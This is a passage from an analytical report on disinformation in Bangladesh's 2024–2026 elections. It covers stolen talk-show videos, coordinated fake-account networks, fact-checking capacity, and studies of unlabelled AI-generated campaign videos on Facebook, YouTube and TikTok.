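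YouTube should find it easier to act on these videos than on a disputed political claim, because its rules on impersonation and copyright do not require it to decide who is right about politics. Jamuna TV, for instance, confirmed that it had not permitted the Yunus video to use its logo. Ananta Yusuf, an editor at The Daily Star, told Toma that slightly cropping or zooming stolen footage could be enough to evade YouTube's detection. Masood Kamal, a journalist whose programmes the channels often stole, said that people searching for his name frequently found the fakes first, and that he lost viewers and income as a result.

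### Who is behind the accounts

Of the 288 videos, 40% attacked the interim government. Qadruddin Shishir, a former fact-checking editor at AFP's Bangladesh bureau, told Toma that criticism of whoever is in power may attract more viewers, but he could not rule out the involvement of a political group. Supporters of both the Awami League and the interim government had shared videos from these channels.

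Chowdhury told Prothom Alo in January 2026 that the accounts and pages that spread disinformation are not difficult to find, but that finding out who is behind them takes investigations that fact-checkers cannot carry out. Chowdhury divided the people involved into those with political or ideological motives and those who do it for money, and thought the visible patterns made it reasonable to suspect political forces. The talk-show videos suggest that the two groups overlap, since a channel can earn money from a video that a party's supporters then spread for free.

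Aman described Dismislab's work on a network of 1,369 Facebook accounts that posted more than 21,000 coordinated comments in favour of the Awami League, beginning just before the January 2024 election. From public comments, outsiders can tell that accounts act together and which party they favour, but not whether the party paid for the comments or even knew about them.

A platform can go further because it holds private records, such as logins and payments. Meta traced the network it removed in 2024 to people associated with the Awami League, although they had tried to hide their identities, according to Dhaka Tribune. Global Voices reported that Meta named Tonmoy Ahmed, a coordinator at the party's research wing, as associated with the network. Meta did not have to decide whether the posts were true. It removes such networks for using fake accounts to mislead people about who is posting,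 as it explained in its *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024).

The Awami League condemned the removal. Mohammad Ali Arafat, then state minister for information, called the report "shamelessly biased", according to UNB, and told Prothom Alo that Meta had given no specific evidence. Ahmed complained that Meta had ignored disinformation from the BNP and claimed that the company had outsourced the report. He also asked how his verified X account could belong to a network of fake Facebook accounts.

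Ahmed's question is a weak defence, because someone can post openly on X and still be connected to fake accounts elsewhere. Meta also described the investigation as internal. Arafat's complaint about evidence is stronger. Meta published its conclusion, but outsiders could not inspect the private records behind it or check whether the company had looked equally hard at the BNP. Meta's record does not suggest a new hostility to the Awami League. Facebook's *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Bangladesh* (2018) had already linked a smaller network to people associated with the same government. The company shared those findings with a research laboratory at the Atlantic Council, which gave outsiders at least some chance to check the attribution.

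Private data helps the public only when a company investigates and publishes what it finds. TikTok did not name anyone behind the covert network it removed. Global Voices reported that some accounts from the network Meta had exposed continued under the same names on X.

Journalists can do some of this work. MRDI (2025), a media development organisation in Dhaka, argued that fact-checks alone risk treating only the symptoms, and ran a fellowship to train journalists to trace disinformation to its source. They would still lack Meta's records. (Ownership is not in doubt for official pages. Facebook restricted access to the Awami League's own page in Bangladesh in December 2026, as bdnews24.com reported in *Facebook restricts Awami League page access in Bangladesh* (2026).)

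### Too few fact-checkers

On 2 November 2025, three months before the election, Digitally Right presented the study *Tackling Election Disinformation in Bangladesh*. DigiBanglaTech describes it as a survey, supported by The Asia Foundation and funded by the British government, but does not say how many people took part or how the researchers chose them. The study counted only 40 to 50 fact-checkers at institutions in Bangladesh, roughly one for every four million people. Most mainstream news outlets had no verification team, and neither election observers nor civil society groups were monitoring digital media.

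Rumor Scanner, a fact-checking organisation with a team of 20, published 2,669 articles in 2024, according to Dhaka Tribune's *The battle against misinformation* (2025). That is a lot for a team of this size, so the shortage of fact-checkers is only part of the problem. It is harder to get corrections to people who have seen the false claim.

Digitally Right proposed a non-partisan forum of fact-checkers and journalists, more training, and closer work with election observers. A forum could reduce duplicated work and bring corrections to newspaper readers. It might also stop newsrooms from spreading fakes. Prothom Alo reported in January 2026 that at least seven political leaders and prominent figures had cited fake photo cards on talk shows, and that two news outlets had published AI-generated pictures of Tarique Rahman's return to Bangladesh.

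But a forum would not change how YouTube handles videos that fact-checkers have debunked. At the study's launch, Sumon Rahman, who directs Fact-Watch, called for platforms to be accountable and said the government of the time lacked leverage over them.

Cooperation with the press remained a problem after the election. Participants at a Digitally Right conference in September 2026 named uncertain funding and distance from the mainstream media as major challenges, according to bdnews24.com's *ফ্যাক্টফেস্ট ২০২৬* (2026) ("FactFest 2026"). Shuvashish Das Ray Dip of Fact-Watch said the number of fact-checking organisations had nevertheless grown in Bangladesh while falling worldwide. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) confirms the global decline, counting 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing.

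### Meta's fact-checking programme

Facebook, unlike YouTube, has a system that connects fact-checks to posts. Meta pays outside organisations to rate posts, and Facebook shows those rated false, altered or partly false lower in people's feeds. The programme started in Bangladesh in 2020 with BOOM, and AFP and Fact-Watch joined the following year, according to Prothom Alo's *Facebook expands its fact checking programme in Bangladesh*. Dismislab was not one of the three, so its verdicts presumably did not lower posts in feeds.

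The partners' powers are limited. In a comment to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, AFP (2025) said it could not take down posts or rate those by politicians. This exemption may have financial consequences, because Facebook bars ads beside labelled misinformation and fact-checkers cannot apply that label to politicians' posts. Das reported for Dismislab in 2026 that lawmakers' accounts had joined Meta's monetisation programmes, one of them the day before the February election. That does not mean these accounts had posted anything false.

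In 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and replaced them with Community Notes, which are written by users. By December AFP was describing a "progressive withdrawal" from the wider programme. In March 2026 the Oversight Board warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that expanding the notes abroad could be dangerous in repressive countries, in crises and in some elections. In September Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, without showing them to other users, and gave no date for a full launch. AFP was still a partner there "and elsewhere", according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

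Bangladesh was not in the test, so the programme there is probably still running in late 2026. The last clear confirmation is from February 2025, when Dhaka Tribune reported that Fact-Watch was still checking Bangla content under a contract dating from 2021. Meta can also scale back a partnership without ending it. In India, it cut its payments to fact-checkers by a third to a half for six months, two people with knowledge of the talks told The Hindu in *Meta to cut pay outs to fact-checking partners in India* (2026). Whether Meta has made similar cuts in Bangladesh is not publicly known.

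## Unlabelled AI campaign videos before the February 2026 election

Fact-checkers can debunk a false claim, but a video of an invented rickshaw puller saying he will vote for a certain party gives them little to check. The video misleads viewers because the man does not exist. Platforms mainly address such videos with AI labels, which are notices that a post contains AI-made or AI-altered material. Meta, YouTube and TikTok all had labelling rules before the February 2026 election, and Dismislab checked twice whether campaign videos in Bangladesh carried the labels.

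### How a video gets its label

Platforms identify AI-generated content through uploaders' declarations or their own detection software. Meta uses both methods under a policy in force since July 2024, as Toma explained in the first of the two studies. It also promises a more prominent label on high-risk content that could mislead the public. TikTok's rules are stricter. Uploaders must mark all realistic AI-generated images, sound and video with TikTok's own label or with a caption, watermark or sticker. TikTok also automatically labels content it recognises as wholly AI-generated or heavily edited with AI. Abrar and Islam write in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* (2026) that YouTube's guidelines require creators to disclose synthetic content, with a prominent label on sensitive subjects such as elections.

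Declaration depends on uploaders, who often have a reason not to disclose that a video is AI-generated. A label would spoil the effect of a clip that a supporter wants to pass off as a street interview. Uploaders who copied a clip from someone else may also not know that it is AI-generated. Toma found party supporters downloading and reposting one another's clips, especially those attacking a shared opponent.

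Automatic detection is meant to catch AI content that uploaders don't declare, but it can miss some. Viewers may not see a label even when a video has one, because a platform may show it in one version of its app but not another.

### Seventy videos in June 2025

In mid-June 2025, supporters of Jamaat-e-Islami, Bangladesh's main Islamist party, began posting AI-generated street interviews. In one, a woman with vermilion in her hair parting, a mark of married Hindu women, said she was voting for Jamaat. In another, a tired rickshaw puller said he wanted justice. Google had released Veo 3, which generates video with sound from a written description, the month before. Veo 3 had largely eliminated the warped faces and awkward voices common in earlier AI videos.

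Supporters of the BNP and of the National Citizen Party, a new student-led party, soon replied with videos of their own. Pro-Awami League accounts joined in, although the interim government had suspended that party's activities. Jamaat's head of publicity, Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, told Dismislab that the videos were not part of an organised campaign, but said the party planned to use AI officially. Accounts tied to senior Jamaat figures had already shared some of the clips.

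Toma collected the AI-generated political videos that appeared on her own Facebook feeds between 18 and 28 June, and removed duplicates. The remaining 70 had over 23 million views in total, an average of about 328,000. The average is a poor guide to a typical video, because a single clip attacking the BNP had 3.5 million views. Facebook's feed also presumably favours popular videos, and it may have shown more AI clips to a researcher who kept watching them.

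One of the main pages behind the videos confirmed that it used Veo 3. For the others, Toma's team relied on signs such as Veo 3's fixed eight-second length, scenes stitched together at that interval, and a slightly mechanical voice.

None of the 70 videos had an AI label. The uploaders had not declared the use of AI, and Meta's software had apparently not detected it.

On TikTok, 9 of the 26 videos in the sample had no visible label. The other 17 had a line at the bottom of the description: "This information is AI-generated and may return results that are not relevant". Toma thought TikTok had probably added this line after detecting AI. But the reference to "results" is odd for a video label, and the line could be a caution about a search feature that appeared beside the clip. If so, TikTok may not have labelled any of the 26 videos.

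Most of these videos were not deepfakes, since they did not imitate real people. Toma compared them to "softfakes", a term that Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, has used for doctored media that makes a candidate more appealing. Toma sent some of the videos to Rumman Chowdhury, who replied that they might be more dangerous than the deepfakes people imagine, "because we're often less on guard". Nobody has tested this in Bangladesh. Another reason to take it seriously is that nobody can deny the words of an invented rickshaw puller, whereas a politician can publicly deny a deepfake, as Nigar could by turning up at polling centres in January 2024.

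### Fifteen days in January 2026

For the second study, Abrar and Islam used daily monitoring to find 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI-generated videos. They collected every video these accounts posted between 1 and 15 January 2026 and kept the AI-generated ones. They did the same for the YouTube channels linked to seven of the accounts and the TikTok accounts linked to two.

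| Platform | AI-generated videos | Without an AI label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 576 | about 346 | 60% |
| YouTube | 181 | 171 | 94.48% |
| TikTok | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Total | 807 | about 567 | about 70% |

The total counts uploads, so a video posted on two platforms appears twice. It also includes some videos that were not election campaigning, and the study does not give their number.

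Facebook's 40% was much better than the other platforms' results, but its "AI info" label was visible only in the main app. People who watched on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app, did not see it. For them, only about ten of the 807 uploads had a visible label, all on YouTube. Abrar and Islam also cited an investigation by Mozilla and AI Forensics that found the same gap in TikTok Lite. Lite apps suit cheap phones and slow connections, so the people missing the labels may well include many who are new to the internet. Meta should be able to fix the gap on Facebook without better detection, since it has already identified these videos as AI-generated.

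The display gap also makes it hard to say whether Facebook improved after June 2025, when Toma found no labels. Toma does not say whether her team checked the videos in the main app. If they used a computer and the gap already existed, they could have missed labels.

The January study also does not specify whether uploaders or Meta's software added the labels. Abrar and Islam found labelled and unlabelled AI videos on the same page, which could mean that the page's owner was careless or that detection was inconsistent. YouTube's result is more surprising. The two videos Abrar and Islam describe in most detail cut to a new scene every eight seconds, which Toma had treated as a sign of Veo. If many of the YouTube videos came from Veo, Google, which owns YouTube, failed to label the output of its own tool.

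The study cannot show how common AI videos were in the campaign. Abrar and Islam chose the 21 accounts because they posted such videos, so the count would have been high even if AI videos were rare on the rest of Facebook. Estimating how common they were would require a random sample of political posts or, better, of what people actually saw. Outside researchers mostly lack that information, which the platforms hold.

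The 70% may not apply to other accounts either. One administrator told Dismislab that he or she ran three of the pages, so a few people's labelling habits could have greatly affected the result. The figure is probably also biased in the platforms' favour, because labelled AI videos were easy to identify, while the researchers could have mistaken convincing unlabelled ones for real footage and left them out.

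AFP's fact-checkers independently reached a similar conclusion. They had documented hundreds of AI-generated videos on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, few with a disclaimer, according to *Coordinated Indian AI disinformation, including ‘Hindu genocide’ claims, threatens Bangladesh elections* (2026), an AFP report in Malay Mail from three days before the vote.

The January videos were more varied than the June ones. An AI policewoman said that Jamaat was immensely popular, and five of the seven people in a "survey" supported Jamaat while two supported the BNP. Young girls asked people to vote for the BNP, and a shopkeeper complained that BNP men ate without paying. Some of the videos were deepfakes, such as those of Tarique Rahman's daughter Zaima asking for votes.

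The administrator wanted an Islamic party in power and denied a direct financial motive, but said the pages earned money. Another page, Uttorbongo Television, had over 90,000 followers. According to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*, the page started in 2021 as "Human Help" and changed its name three times. It began posting AI-style political videos on 15 December 2025, days after the election schedule was announced.

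Abrar and Islam took approving comments as a sign that viewers thought the people were real, which is as weak as evidence here as it was for the withdrawal videos of 2024. Sumon Rahman told them that the videos would "undoubtedly" affect voters, because people readily believe and share whatever suits their side. That is plausible, but neither study measured any effect on votes. (It also suggests a limit to labels, since a partisan might share a labelled video anyway.)

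### Chowdhury's remarks and the volume of fakes

In the same AFP report, Chowdhury said, "We are noticing a huge amount of fake information compared to other times". AFP also paraphrased Chowdhury as saying that free AI tools had made sophisticated fakes easier to create. Chowdhury gave no figures, and the quote refers to all fake information, not just AI-generated content.

Chowdhury's December 2023 warning about mass production came true for AI campaign videos. On Facebook alone, 21 accounts had posted an average of 38 AI videos a day. The price of the tools had fallen from $24 a month to nothing, if Chowdhury was right about free ones. The election was also a real contest this time, which gave campaigners a reason to make the videos.

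It is less clear that the prediction came true for disinformation in the narrower sense of false claims. In *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines*, Raso (2026) counted 4,131 separate false claims that nine fact-checking organisations debunked in 2025. AI played a part in 417 (10%). The rest involved old footage, forged photo cards and other familiar methods.

The total was 30% higher than the 3,167 in 2024, which fits Chowdhury's remark about volume. More fact-checking could explain some of the rise. AI cannot explain most of it, because even if there had been no AI cases in 2024, the 417 AI cases would make up less than half of the increase of 964.

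The proportion of false claims that were AI-generated was only slightly higher around the election. In *2026 election misinformation trends*, Raso counted 1,185 false political claims between 11 December 2025 and 20 February 2026, and 150 of them, about 13%, were AI-generated. Of the 528 claims directly about the election, more than half were graphics imitating news outlets. The busiest period was the 48 hours before polling, when the law forbids campaigning. Fact-checkers recorded 95 false election claims in those two days, but only 11 AI-generated political fakes of any kind.

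AI-generated videos also falsely announced the withdrawal of two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari. Fake withdrawal videos had targeted two candidates in 2024 as well, so cheaper tools had not made the tactic widespread, at least not in cases that fact-checkers caught.

Raso's counts would leave out most of the campaign videos, because fact-checkers usually can't rate an invented voter's opinion as false. This could explain why Abrar and Islam found more AI videos in 15 days than the number of AI fakes fact-checkers debunked in all of 2025.

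Other counts differ for similar reasons. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) reports that The Daily Star found nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) draws on a review of 72 fact-checked cases, 47 of which targeted the BNP. It calls the vote the country's "first AI-saturated election". That description suits the campaign videos better than the fact-checked cases, because about 20 of the 72 were fake quotations on photo cards, which people in Bangladesh had been forging without AI for years.

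### The election code and the calls for disclosure

Bangladesh did not ban AI in the campaign, but its code of conduct for parties and candidates forbade using it with "dishonest intent" in any election matter. A second clause barred parties, candidates and anyone acting for a candidate from making or sharing false, misleading, biased or defamatory content, with or without AI, to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation.

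Abrar and Islam asked the Election Commission's spokesman, Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, what "dishonest intent" meant. He said it mainly meant spreading false information, and that criticism was acceptable if it contained nothing false or fabricated. It is unclear how this applies to the typical campaign video. The shopkeeper who complains about BNP men is fabricated, but the video might express an opinion that many real shopkeepers hold. The second clause also doesn't clearly cover supporters who act on their own, as the makers of the Jamaat videos said they did.

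Mollick told AFP that the commission had set up a unit to monitor social media and was working with Meta. When the unit found harmful and misleading content, it announced that the content was fake. Such announcements can help counter a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, but they are of little use against hundreds of invented voters.

Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Abrar and Islam that the law was not clear enough. He wanted compulsory disclaimers on AI content and said the commission could still order them for the rest of the campaign. AFP found that few videos had a disclaimer three days before the vote, which suggests that the commission either issued no such order or issued one that had little effect.

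Abrar and Islam pointed to India as a model. Before the state election in Bihar, India's Election Commission required parties and candidates to mark AI-generated or altered content with a notice, such as "AI-Generated", covering at least 10% of the picture. Unlike Facebook's label, a notice inside the picture appears in every version of the app and stays on the video when someone copies it. But people can crop it out, and a rule for political parties would again miss independent supporters unless platforms enforced it too.

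Tropa Majumdar, an academic who runs an advertising agency, told Toma that the videos are unethical because the people in them do not exist, but that they become harder to stop once the maker has disclosed the use of AI. Government and civil society then have to educate viewers. A labelling rule would in effect let parties campaign with invented voters as long as they disclosed it. That still seems better than a broad ban on "biased" content, which officials could use against ordinary criticism.

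Barua asked for AI labels, and so did Fahmidul Haq of Bard College in Toma's study. No such request from Chowdhury is on record. Chowdhury gave the keynote paper at a seminar on election misinformation in April 2025, but UNDP's *Seminar Calls for Collective Action to Tackle Electoral Misinformation* (2025) does not report its contents. Chowdhury is known to have asked for disclosure of who pays for political ads. Support for AI labels would be consistent with that request, but attributing it to Chowdhury would be a guess.

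Digitally Right had a chance to raise the matter with Meta and TikTok at the UNESCO workshop in January 2026. According to Dhaka Tribune's *UNESCO Dhaka brings together digital platforms, civil society to protect election information* (2026), the discussions covered AI-generated content and deepfakes, Fact-Watch spoke about checking election claims, and Digitally Right presented digital safety tools. Meta and TikTok described the difficulties of enforcement. The article mentions no promise about labels and does not list YouTube among the participants. It appeared on 22 January, the day the official campaign began and three weeks before the vote.

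### Since the election

The Election Commission has focused on candidates. In June 2026 it published a draft code for local elections that bars candidates and their supporters from using AI-generated or edited content with dishonest intent, as Dhaka Times (2026) reported. Naming supporters closes one gap in the earlier code. Candidates would also have to give officials their social media account details before campaigning online, and could lose their candidacy for breaking the rules. But a candidate may not control what supporters post, and an opponent could pose as a supporter and post a banned video to get the candidate into trouble.

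The commission issued the final code for upazila (subdistrict) elections on 3 September. It bans misleading uses of AI, according to vnewsbd.com (2026). Manab Zamin (2026) reported in August that local elections were due to begin with union councils, the lowest tier, in December 2026 or January 2027.

The government has mostly announced plans. Zahir Uddin Swapon, the information minister, told Parliament in July that the government had launched two projects against the misuse of AI and deepfakes, and that agreements signed in China covered the exchange of AI technology and experience. BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026) gives no budget or timetable for the projects. In September, while the government was drafting a tougher cyber law, the prime minister's information adviser, Zahed Ur Rahman, said that legal protection alone could not stop misinformation,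 as quoted in The Bangladesh Today's *Zahed for developing social, political awareness to prevent misinformation* (2026).

Technology companies attended a UN-organised dialogue in Dhaka in August. Participants called for platform accountability, and the organisers planned a policy brief. UNDP's *Speakers Call for Stronger Action on Information Integrity* (2026) does not name the companies or record any commitment from them.

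AI fakes were still circulating on 1 December, when the army warned about AI-generated falsehoods against it and advised people to look for inconsistencies in picture and sound, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026). This advice is becoming less useful because newer video tools produce fewer of these flaws.

Two days later the chief election commissioner, AMM Nasir Uddin, warned that some candidates might use AI fakes in the local elections. 24 Live Newspaper (2026) reported that he also said people increasingly blamed AI whenever something political happened, so the public could no longer tell what was real. Diya had described a similar danger in 2023, that politicians would dismiss real evidence as fake. Nasir Uddin gave no example, so it is unclear whether any Bangladeshi politician has yet succeeded in doing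 this.
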